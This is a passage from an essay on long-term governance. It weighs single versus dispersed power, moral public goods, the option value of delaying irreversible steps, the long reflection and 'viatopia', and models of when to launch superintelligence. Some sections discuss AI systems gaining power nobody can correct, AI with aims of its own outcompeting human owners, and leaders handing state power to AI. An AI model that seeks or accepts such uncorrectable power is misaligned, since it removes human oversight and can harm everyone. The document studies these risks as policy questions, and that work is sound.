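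MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views are hard to satisfy even among those on which value levels off, so that a modest share of the universe is nearly as good as all of it. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that in practice its value is still proportional to resources. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, then one star's worth of bad things among 10²² stars could keep the future from being mostly great. A view is easily satisfied only if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling. They find such a view implausible because a tiny change in the balance could turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

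Their argument removes the simplest reason for sharing power, which is that good values might need only a small share. On the proportional views, a single ruler and shared power remain tied. A view on which bad things are intolerable may even favour the single ruler, since a good ruler could prevent them everywhere, whereas in a shared world somebody would probably cause some. But that view also makes a cruel ruler much worse than a worthless one, so gambling on a single ruler could still be terrible.

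Counting only the chance of crossing the "mostly great" threshold would favour the ruler, by 10% to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against this, since going from 10% to 20% of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%. In an example from Goldstein and Salib, a small group with good morals could seize power and have a 20% chance of achieving half of all possible value, while keeping markets and democracy would achieve 45% for certain. Seizing power is worth only 10% in expectation, although it is the only option with any chance of reaching half. A low fraction need not mean a bleak world. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

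### Would people come to agree?

If nearly everyone eventually reached the right values and acted on them, the number of rulers would hardly matter, because even a dictator would probably do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* and report that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed this convergence would happen.

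It is doubtful that people's values will converge. People now agree on the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may not survive once technology lets everyone pursue their final aims directly. Even two people who think that only happiness matters would still have to agree on which experiences are happiest and what kinds of brain or computer produce them with the fewest resources. If there is an objective moral truth, it may seem so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If there isn't, there is no obvious reason why different people would reach the same conclusions on reflection.

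Greater wealth may not help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their fortunes, but they give away about $50 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in a minority who reach the right values and bargain with everyone else. Partly because of these arguments, MacAskill now estimates that a surviving future will achieve 5–10% of its potential on average, up from his 2022 estimate of below 1%.

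### What a minority could get by trading

A minority that holds a tenth of the resources can bargain with other groups, whereas a group with a one-in-ten chance of becoming the single ruler has nothing to offer the winner if it loses.

Compromise is easiest when two groups want different things. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

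Groups that want the same resources need a use for them that suits both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. How much this helps depends on how good each side considers the compromise. Suppose one group controls 10% of resources, a group with different values controls the other 90%, and each considers some hybrid use 60% as good as its own favourite. Without a deal, the minority gets 0.10 and the majority 0.90, each by its own standards. The majority would refuse to put everything into the hybrid, because it would then get only 0.60. It would accept at most a quarter of all resources in hybrid use, with the rest in its own favourite use, which would give the minority 0.15. With a hybrid that each side considers 80% as good, the minority could get up to 0.40. With one that is 95% as good, everything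 could go to the hybrid and both sides would get 0.95.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think two groups are unlikely to find a good hybrid of their goals if each wants as much as possible of one very particular thing. Similar groups may have the least to trade. For example, worshippers of two rival gods could probably each strike a better bargain with an environmentalist than with each other.

Goldstein and Salib reply that such groups could still gain by specialising, which doesn't require a hybrid. They add that even a backward civilisation could trade with an advanced one by doing what it is least bad at. Inventions could also keep increasing what a fixed stock of resources yields after everyone has claimed a share. If these gains raised every owner's output by half, the value of the minority's tenth would rise from 0.1 to 0.15. But a single ruler could also have one laboratory work on propulsion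 and another on computers, because groups with different skills can specialise even if they share the same values. The reply is a good answer to the worry that trade will end, but it favours shared power only if a singleton would be worse at inventing things.

### Threats

Groups that can trade can also threaten each other. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob does. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends the resources on something he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, Bob would have preferred a world without Alice.

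Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose carried-out threats use up 1% of all resources in an otherwise perfect future. That future is worth 0.98 of a perfect one if each unit of bad cancels one unit of good, but it is worse than extinction if each unit of bad cancels a hundred. A world in which only a tenth of resources do good starts with far less value, which would fall to zero if each unit of bad cancelled ten units of good.

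People with good values may also be unwilling to make threats, so they could lose most of their share to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A sole ruler faces no such danger from within, which is an advantage of undivided power. However, a cruel ruler might do the same harm without making any threats.

If people could prevent such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade could produce a mostly great future on every view they consider except the proportional ones. They are not sure that any legal system could prevent these threats while remaining stable and acceptable to everyone. Existing laws forbid blackmail and threats of violence but allow many other harmful threats. They acknowledge that they have not looked into the subject closely, and little public research exists, partly because publicising the idea of such threats might encourage people to make them.

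### Goods that everyone wants a little

An ideal trade between two equal groups can at most double what each gets. A hundredfold gain would require using resources in a way that a hundred value systems all considered nearly ideal. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe a more promising kind of bargain in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

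Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and each gains 0.01 whenever anyone pays for a unit of such a good. A unit costs the giver 1 and is worth 10 to the group, but nobody gives alone, because the giver would lose 0.99. If everyone gives one unit, each agent gains 10 and pays 1, for a profit of 9. But an agent who keeps the money while the others give makes 9.99, so each would rather let the others pay.

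A sole ruler with the same tastes would never buy a unit, since only the ruler's own 0.01 would count. Fifty agents wouldn't buy one even if they cooperated perfectly, because it would be worth only 0.5 to them together. Buying one takes more than a hundred agents. Unlike in the base case, nobody here has especially good values, but a large group can fund something good because its members all care about it slightly.

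How much this favours dispersed power depends on what people want. The table shows the share of resources that goes to the moral public good. The first row is an example from Davidson and colleagues. Ten billion people divide $100 trillion, and each values simulations of themselves five billion times as much as the moral public good. The next two rows apply their formulas to invented cases with a hundred people, and the last row assumes that everyone always gives 5%.

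| What people want | One ruler | Many who don't coordinate | Many who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and shared goods, without limit | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Less of each good, the more they have (square roots) | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| Private goods only up to a fixed limit | 99.9% | 90% | 90% |
| To give a fixed share of their income | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the ruler grows tired of private luxuries and spends half of everything on the shared good. A hundred people who don't coordinate spend only 1% on it, because each buys private luxuries first and hopes the others will pay. Dispersing power can therefore be the worst choice when people can't act together. In the third row, the ruler does best because only one person's appetite has to be satisfied before the rest goes to the shared good.

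The good that everyone wants might also be worthless or harmful. Davidson and colleagues give the examples of leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves and punishing wrongdoers excessively. People might instead cooperate in smaller groups. If nationalists value their nation's good a hundred times as much as a universal one, they would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

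### Paying for them without a world government

Taxation is the usual solution, and Davidson and colleagues think it is the best available. Taxation doesn't necessarily require a singleton. In the example with 1,000 agents, a state of 200 would vote for the tax, because each unit spent on the good would be worth a combined 2 to its own citizens. Five such states would all fund the good without a treaty, but twenty states of 50 would need one.

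How large a state must be depends on how strongly people prefer their private goods. If they value them five billion times as much, as in the first row of the table, two equal states of five billion would only break even, and the tax would have to cover most of humanity. Davidson and colleagues find ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. At the more plausible ratios, a few large states would be enough.

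Goldstein and Salib explain why democracies in particular might spend the money this way. A leader who has 100 to spend and needs ten supporters can give each of them 10, which they would prefer to a public good worth 5 to everybody. A leader who needs 51 supporters can give each of them less than 2, so the public good is the cheaper way to stay in power. The same reasoning applies equally to a world republic and to each of several democracies.

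Voluntary contracts would avoid forcing people to pay for things they don't want, but they are fragile. Suppose a contract takes effect only if all 1,000 agents sign. If each has a 99.9% chance of signing, it succeeds only about 37% of the time. A contract that needs 900 signatures is safer, but it gives people a reason not to sign. If each of the others has a 90% chance of signing, one more signature has about a 4% chance of being decisive, which brings the signer a net gain of 8. It has about a 48% chance of being unnecessary because the contract would have succeeded anyway, which wastes 1. On average the signer gains 0.34 and loses 0.48, so it's better not to sign.

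With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good. Others would then have no reason to include them in the contract, so they could keep their money while others paid for what they used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. Davidson and colleagues have not ruled out a better mechanism, especially one with several rounds in which people can see who contributed before.

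A much more speculative possibility is that even a dictator would fund moral public goods. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents who reason similarly, a ruler's decision to fund a shared good is evidence that the others will do so too. A ruler who treated this evidence as a reason to act would get a huge return on a small sacrifice. That would remove much of the advantage of dispersed power, but the argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the distant agents' decisions match the ruler's.

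### Do good outcomes need good values?

The base case assumed that resources owned by people with bad or selfish values do no good. That is too pessimistic if Goldstein and Salib are right that selfish people in a market still make each other better off. A selfish dictator may use the universe to satisfy one person, while selfish owners in a market have to satisfy a great many. Suppose selfishly owned resources are worth 0.3 per unit in such a market and nothing under a selfish dictator. Then, even if nobody's values improve, the shared world is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37, compared with 0.1 for the single ruler.

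The size of this advantage depends on how closely people's interests match what is good overall. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that self-interest gives nobody a reason to create additional happy lives, and might lead people to create digital servants whose lives are barely worth living. The best experiences might also be so alien that no existing person could have them without becoming somebody else. A selfish world could therefore be far better than ours and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, though a selfish dictator would probably create even less of value.

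### Who would win sole power?

The base case also assumed that the ruler is picked at random. MacAskill worries that struggles for world power favour sadists and psychopaths, which would make a ruler with good values less likely. Unclaimed space may similarly go to whoever is "most-willing and most-able" to grab it. If people with good values are half as likely as others to win power, the chance of a good ruler falls from 10% to about 5%, while people with good values would still hold 10% of the resources in a world that divided them equally.

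MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it is usually a mistake for someone who is sure their values are good to seek as much power as possible. If nobody else would ever come to share those values, a person who went from a billionth of all power to a hundred times that would add only about a millionth of what total power could achieve. If many others would come to share them, the future is already likely to be much better, and the same person could probably do more good by reducing extinction risk or improving the future in other ways.

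This argument has less force for the few people who have a real chance of ruling the world. They would need good evidence that their values were better than a random person's, since most people who have tried to conquer the world were probably also confident that theirs were.

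## When is it worth delaying a decision that cannot be undone?

People who lack good evidence that their values are right can look for more before they do anything permanent. Economists worked out what such waiting is worth when they were studying whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, saw that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits omits option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open when it is irreversible and more information is coming. A developer who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the land after building on it if it turns out to be precious.

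Take a step that gains 100 with probability 0.7 and loses 150 with probability 0.3. Acting now is worth

$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 150 = 25$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the step looks like a good bet. But suppose the truth will come out in a few years, and waiting for it costs 5% of any gain. Someone who waits will take the step only if it is good, so waiting is worth

$$0.95 \times (0.7 \times 100 + 0.3 \times 0) = 66.5$$

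The result is general. If *B* is the uncertain benefit of the step,

$$E[\max(B, 0)] \ge \max(E[B], 0)$$

In the example, the left side is 70 and the right side is 25. A person who learns before choosing can pick the better option in each case, instead of one option for all cases. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that option value can therefore never be negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should wait in this example.

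Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the value of learning from the rest of the value of waiting. Somebody who waited and learned nothing could still take the same gamble later, which would be worth 95% of 25, or 23.75. The other 42.75 of the 66.5 is the value of learning. Acting now makes sense only if it is worth more than the full 66.5.

### When waiting stops paying

If we learn nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 23.75, slightly less than acting at once. Waiting for a test that is right only 60% of the time is also useless, because the result wouldn't change the decision. Even after a bad result, the step's expected value is still just above zero, so a sensible person would take it anyway. A test that is right 80% of the time makes waiting worth about 45, because a bad result would be a reason to stop.

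Waiting can also be the worse choice if the opportunity might disappear. If the chance of losing it in the meantime is *r*, waiting is worth 66.5 × (1 − *r*), which falls below the 25 from acting now once *r* exceeds about 62%. If the opportunity would be lost in a disaster that also destroyed an existing world worth 100, and acting now would prevent that disaster, the limit drops to about 25%.

If people could pay a fee to undo the step once they knew it was bad, acting now would be better than waiting whenever the fee was below about 12.

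Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Often, though, people can get the information only by acting. They can't find out how a society on Mars would govern itself if everyone stays on Earth, and in such cases they learn more from a small trial than from waiting. Arrow and Fisher's result also concerns all-or-nothing choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that when people can choose how much to do, the case for holding back still applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, though it fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

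Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD points out in its account of cost-benefit analysis that money spent on specialised equipment often can't be recovered. If the world spends heavily to guard against a danger that turns out to be imaginary, it may not get the money back.

### Which decisions are really irreversible?

*Long reflection*, an EA Forum wiki entry, lists settling space, setting up global governance and enhancing human minds among the decisions that critics call large-scale and irreversible. MacAskill adds locking in values. Creating new kinds of minds probably belongs on the list too. But each item covers several decisions, some much easier to reverse than others.

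Settling space is irreversible mainly at long distances. People could abandon a base on the Moon, but a ship on its way to another galaxy would be very hard to recall. If it flew at 99% of the speed of light, a radio message sent a year after its departure would take 99 years to reach it, and whoever was on board could ignore the order. On who should own space, MacAskill and Moorhouse have raised, without endorsing them, a ban on developing it, collective ownership, and equal shares for everyone. Goldstein and Salib object that collective ownership weakens the incentive to use resources well, while very small shares make it hard to assemble enough of them for a large project. They would hand out clear, medium-sized property rights, even to whoever arrived first, and let trade correct the result. If they are right, the first allocation is fairly reversible and there is little reason to delay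 it. However, trade can't correct an allocation if the owners want to keep their territory forever and nobody can make them share it.

Developers retrain AI systems all the time, so writing down a system's values does not make them irreversible. The irreversible step is to give a system so much power that nobody can correct it, or to give its owners so much power that nobody can make them correct it. People could build very capable AI and delay that step if they noticed when they were about to take it, but noticing may be difficult. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event to keep its models simple, but acknowledges that the real process may be a gradual series of advances and deployments.

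New minds are a harder case because undoing their creation might be wrong even when it is easy. A company can delete a program in seconds, but if the program is conscious, deleting it may be a kind of killing. Goldstein and Salib argue that AI systems with goals of their own should have legal rights and duties, since this would give them a reason to behave well. But a society that regretted creating such systems would find it harder to reverse the decision once they owned property and could defend it in court. The systems could also copy themselves easily, so even a small trial might not stay small. Enhanced people raise a similar problem, since they might refuse to give up their new abilities.

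The case for delay is strongest for launches to distant stars, for transfers of power that nobody could reverse, and for creating large numbers of minds that may matter morally. It is much weaker for early experiments in these areas, because experiments may be the only way to learn what the larger decisions would involve.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for delay is the long reflection, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what it values before taking irreversible steps. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) makes it the second of three phases. *What is existential security* sets out the sequence, in which humanity should first reach "existential security", where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflect, and only then try to achieve its full potential.

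Ord suggests this would take centuries or more, the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million. Even a million years is short compared with the billions of years that civilisation might last. MacAskill has compared it to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career.

Security has to come first because small risks add up over time, including the risk of a permanent singleton. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% per century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection, but almost no chance of surviving a million. Keeping the total risk over a million years to about 1% would require a risk of one in a million per century.

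Critics reply that humanity can't reach this kind of security without making the decisions it was supposed to postpone. For example, a civilisation that settled other planets to survive a disaster on Earth would already have decided to settle space, and one that set up a world government to prevent war would already have decided how to govern the world. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could reach such a period of reflection at all, and others object that keeping everyone to it would take worldwide coercion.

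I think the first of these objections shows that the phases would overlap, but it doesn't refute the idea, because some routes to security close fewer options than others. A treaty that lapses after thirty years leaves more options open than a permanent world government, and a colony on Mars leaves more open than a fleet of ships heading for other galaxies.

It is less clear how much people would learn from the reflection. If philosophers were still divided after 10,000 years, the world would have gained very little to make up for what it lost by waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves doubt that people's values will converge. But reflection could be useful even without agreement, because it might reveal that some popular plan was terrible by almost everyone's standards, much as a fairly reliable test can rule out a bad step without identifying the best one.

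The quality of the debate matters too. Ord observes that true ideas do not spread just because they are true, and that rigorous debate gives them more of an advantage. Goldstein and Salib suggest that liberal societies have been reflecting for centuries through politics and markets, and wonder what new process the proposal would add. One answer is a rule, which ordinary politics lacks, that irreversible steps must wait until the debate is finished.

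AI could shorten the reflection. A superintelligent system might do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if its conclusions differed greatly from what people believed. Forcing people to obey would be illiberal, but if the system could only argue its case, people might ignore it. MacAskill has said that it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them offer arguments while people make the final judgements, at least at first. That would limit the speed of the reflection, because people would need time to understand the arguments.

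### Viatopia

MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one version of a wider idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), he uses the word "viatopia" for a society that has not yet reached its final form but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they know that climbing to higher ground helps.

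MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but their designs have usually looked dreadful to later generations. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill thinks this is not enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once and society has to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser first.

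A viatopia would probably have things that are useful whatever people want, including wealth, scientific knowledge, trade, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. The list, which MacAskill calls provisional, also includes enough stability to stop anyone from easily overturning these arrangements. A viatopia would therefore lock in some of its institutions, at least for a while, to leave other things open.

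Viatopia need not last long, because superintelligence might complete the reflection quickly, according to a footnote in the newsletter edition of Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* One reader asks whether society should remain a viatopia forever, always open to a better idea. This would avoid a premature final choice, but keeping options open adds no value if nobody ever uses them, so a permanent viatopia would be attractive only if life in it were very good in itself.

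Another footnote formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means an outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% for a surviving future is right, we are far from meeting this standard.

Goldstein and Salib object to the threshold. They compare a coup that has a 20% chance of reaching 50% of the maximum with a liberal society that is certain to reach 45%. Only the coup could produce a viatopia, and they are not sure which option viatopians should choose. They also ask what would happen if the liberal society were worth only 15%, which would still be better than the coup's expected 10%.

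The objection works against anyone who tries to maximise the chance of reaching viatopia, but the definition doesn't require anyone to do that. Somebody could accept it and still choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the liberal one in both cases. MacAskill also counts the whole history of a society as part of the outcome, so on some moral views a future that began with a coup could never be near-best. Still, targets tend to become goals, and if governments or AI companies adopted viatopia as theirs, somebody would probably argue that a society worth 45% was a failure and that a gamble was justified. It would be safer to treat 50% as a rough description of being on track.

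### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced technology could prevent most of these deaths, a ten-year delay would result in roughly as many deaths as there are people in Latin America. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to existing dangers such as nuclear war.

The third cost is the loss of resources as the universe expands. Ord notes that entire galaxies move beyond our reach every year. These are a tiny share of the total. If we lost access to ten of the roughly 20 billion galaxies we could affect each year, a delay of a thousand years would lose 0.00005% of them, and a delay of a million years would lose about 0.05%.

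If value is proportional to resources, a million-year delay would therefore be worth it, considering only this loss, if it reduced existential risk by more than 0.05 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. That conclusion depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Anyone who cares only about people alive today will find even a fifty-year delay terrible, since many of them would die before it ended.

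### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the side of the people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut the risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If the choice were between launching it now and never launching it, a launch would increase life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it killed everyone satisfied

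$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which means any risk below about 97%. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

But "now or never" is the comparison that Arrow and Fisher warned against, and Bostrom goes on to consider waiting. Let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, $p_0$ the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The best time to wait is

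$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

or zero if this comes out negative. The table applies the formula to several cases.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
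| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits are best only when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly falls at all, people usually learn too little and safety improves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The risk that remains at the best time to stop waiting is surprisingly high. Under the formula, if safety improves by 10% a year, that time comes when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%.

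The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, somebody with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, while somebody with five years left should want an immediate launch. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would therefore usually favour an earlier date. Other assumptions favour a later one. For example, people should be more cautious if they value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries.

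In his more detailed models, researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors. He expects very rapid progress in safety during the first weeks or months after the system is built, then diminishing returns. The best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. This applies Hanemann's point about where information comes from to AI, since waiting before there is anything to test may teach little.

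A fixed launch date is a poor plan when developers can test the system first. In one model, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Ignoring any improvement in safety, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. As Bostrom says, testing helps only if they are willing to let the results change their decision.

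### Whose interests count?

Bostrom says that his paper doesn't support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, which makes an enormous difference. Binder had already weighed the danger of launching AGI against the other extinction risks that accumulate while humanity waits, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). In Bostrom's summary of Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the proportional improvement in safety each year has fallen to the level of that background risk.

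If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, this rule implies that humanity should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is below 1%. For the same rate of progress, Bostrom's simplest formula gave a wait of 9.4 years and a launch risk of 19%. At present death rates, about 1.8 billion people would die in the additional 28 years. Whether protecting everybody who might live later justifies those deaths is a moral question outside the scope of both models.

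Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, partly because waiting has its own risks. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, and the people who decide when to launch may well be thinking about their own lives.

Some readers rejected Bostrom's paper altogether. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats it as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the forum post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expects people to quote the calculation in favour of acceleration, even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Another commenter replied that the calculation is one part of a more complicated view. That defence seems fair. The interests of people alive today are a real reason not to wait indefinitely,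 but a model that counts only those interests can't be used to work out how long humanity as a whole should wait.

### Delays that never end

A delay has option value only if somebody eventually uses the option. Bostrom warns that a short pause in AI development could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. In the example at the start, waiting is worth 66.5 if people act on what they learn, and nothing if they never act. A 62% chance of endless postponement would be as bad as a 62% chance of losing the opportunity in a disaster.

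He describes how this might happen even if everyone wanted to launch eventually. Leaders might think "not today" whenever the date arrived, just as a swimmer may keep putting off getting into cold water for another minute. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait a few decades, and by then a new generation with the same reason would have replaced them.

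Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent excessive delay, and he worries more about it under a single dominant power or an international body with broad control over timing. A singleton could more easily wait for information, but it would have no rival to force it to act. Among independent powers, a single impatient one can take the step and end the wait for everyone.

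## Who could enforce a delay without ruling everything else?

If any one power can end a worldwide delay by acting early, someone must be able to restrain every power capable of acting. The enforcer would have to detect who was preparing the forbidden step, stop them, and withstand their attempts to escape its control. An authority that could do this to the strongest states would already have much of what Bostrom requires of a singleton. People who want to delay irreversible decisions might therefore first have to make one of the largest, which is to create that authority.

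When Toby Ord proposed the long reflection, he warned that a world with a single point of control could increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values (quoted in Hanson 2021, *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*). He guesses that "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" would be enough to keep people in one or two countries from endangering everyone else. How small that minimum can be depends on which activities have to be delayed.

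### Stopping all irreversible change

Hanson thinks even the least powerful authority that could enforce a delay would need enormous power, because most irreversible change is ordinary change. People's small choices tend to push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. For example, no one decided that American cities should depend on cars, but rebuilding them to work without cars would now cost a fortune. An authority that only wanted to prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics could concentrate on arsenals and laboratories, but one that wanted to prevent all lasting change for centuries would have to supervise almost everything people build, buy and teach their children. Hanson says that coordination on this scale would deserve the name "world government".

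He also doubts that the reflection would ever end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to debating values would come to think it proper, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it. For example, if twenty blocs must all agree and each independently has a 90% chance of voting to end the reflection, the vote succeeds only about 12% of the time.

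Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion by considering economic growth. An economy that grows by 3% a year is roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to spend those two centuries preparing for such a change would first have to prevent it, which would mean blocking even modest growth. They wonder whether a long reflection would require bans on AI development and on settling space.

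The objection is very strong against the longest versions of the proposal, because even 0.1% annual growth would multiply output about 22,000 times in 10,000 years. It is much weaker against short delays, since 3% annual growth multiplies output by only about 2.4 in thirty years. Growth also need not bring irreversible change. A society could become far richer and still not send ships to other galaxies, provided somebody could enforce only the rule against sending them.

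Having an AI complete the reflection in an hour would avoid the problem of growth. Stocker considers this the best reply to his own doubts about sustaining a reflection. He cites an estimate that a computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, about a million times as many as all human brains have performed in history. But people would first have to build the machine, and Stocker points out that they could make irreversible mistakes before it was finished.

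Part of the dilemma that Goldstein and Salib raise about such a machine concerns enforcement. Whoever made its verdict binding would rule the world. If the verdict were not binding, someone would still have to restrain those who wanted to act at once.

### Delaying only a few named steps

Hanson allows that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time. That suggests delaying only distant launches, permanent transfers of power and the mass creation of new minds, while everything else carries on. Biologists did something similar during the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA, when they paused one kind of experiment and continued their other research.

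Launches look like the easiest of these to police, at least at first, because they need large, conspicuous equipment that few can afford. But economic growth would gradually make them affordable to more countries. If a launch costs 10% of current annual world output, then after 200 years of 3% growth the same launch would cost less than 0.03% of world output, roughly Iceland's share today. Almost every country could then attempt one, so the enforcer would have to watch them all.

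New minds would be harder to police because a company could create them inside an ordinary data centre, and nobody has a reliable test for which programs are conscious. Transfers of power may be the hardest to police because they can happen gradually. A government might put its police, then its army, then its courts under AI systems that its leader controls, and every step before the last might look reversible. To stop this in time, an outside authority would have to judge how states govern themselves, which is close to governing them.

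Some powers would also have a selfish reason to break the delay. Stocker argues that this could make it unravel, since the likelier it is that somebody will break it, the less anyone gains by waiting. Suppose each power gains 100 if everybody waits until the end, 60 if it breaks the delay first, and 10 if another power does. If *q* is the chance that somebody else breaks it, waiting is better when

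$$100(1-q) + 10q > 60$$

or when *q* is below about 44%. With ten other powers, each of which has an independent 5% chance of breaking the delay, *q* is about 40%, so waiting is slightly better. With twenty it is about 64%, and each power does better to rush.

Waiting remains the better choice for a power that trusts the others enough, so Stocker goes too far in concluding that people who understood these incentives would give the reflection no chance of being completed. An enforcer could also make the prize smaller. If going first gained only 30, waiting would be better as long as *q* was below about 78%, which it would be even with twenty others. States could shrink the prize by refusing to recognise early claims to territory, which would take much less surveillance than preventing every launch. However, this works only if someone can later take the territory away, and nobody could catch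 a fleet already on its way to another galaxy.

Even a modest rule is less likely to survive the longer it has to last. Stocker counts 10,000 years as 500 generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that all of them would keep it is less than 1%. A narrow delay therefore seems feasible for decades, and perhaps for longer if the step being delayed is large and easy to see.

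### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a way to gain time for reflection without stopping anything, which he calls decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes thinking about what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to rely on whichever AI is available first. Christiano wants people to be able to work out their values without competition influencing the result.

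He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could agree to pause their competition while they think, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Instead, each could let AI systems earn money, fight if necessary, and keep their owner safe. Alice and Bob could take years to decide what they want, then tell the systems how to use whatever the systems have gained. Growth could continue meanwhile, so this avoids much of Hanson's objection and much of Goldstein and Salib's.

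The plan depends on AI systems that reliably do what their owners want. If the AI systems that compete best have aims of their own, Alice must either fall behind Bob or empower a machine that may later compete with her. Even a small difference in performance would matter. If Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, and his systems earn 5% a year while the ones she trusts earn 4.5%, she would own about 38% of their combined wealth after a century.

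Persuasion is another difficulty because it is part of both activities. Alice and Bob can learn from each other's arguments, but each also has a motive to mislead the other, and to become cleverer quickly to do it better. They could think separately for a long time, or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but Christiano doubts there is a clean solution. Bargaining also gets harder, because although both would gladly promise beforehand to treat the loser well, the winner has little reason to do so if machines settle the contest before Alice and Bob have agreed on anything.

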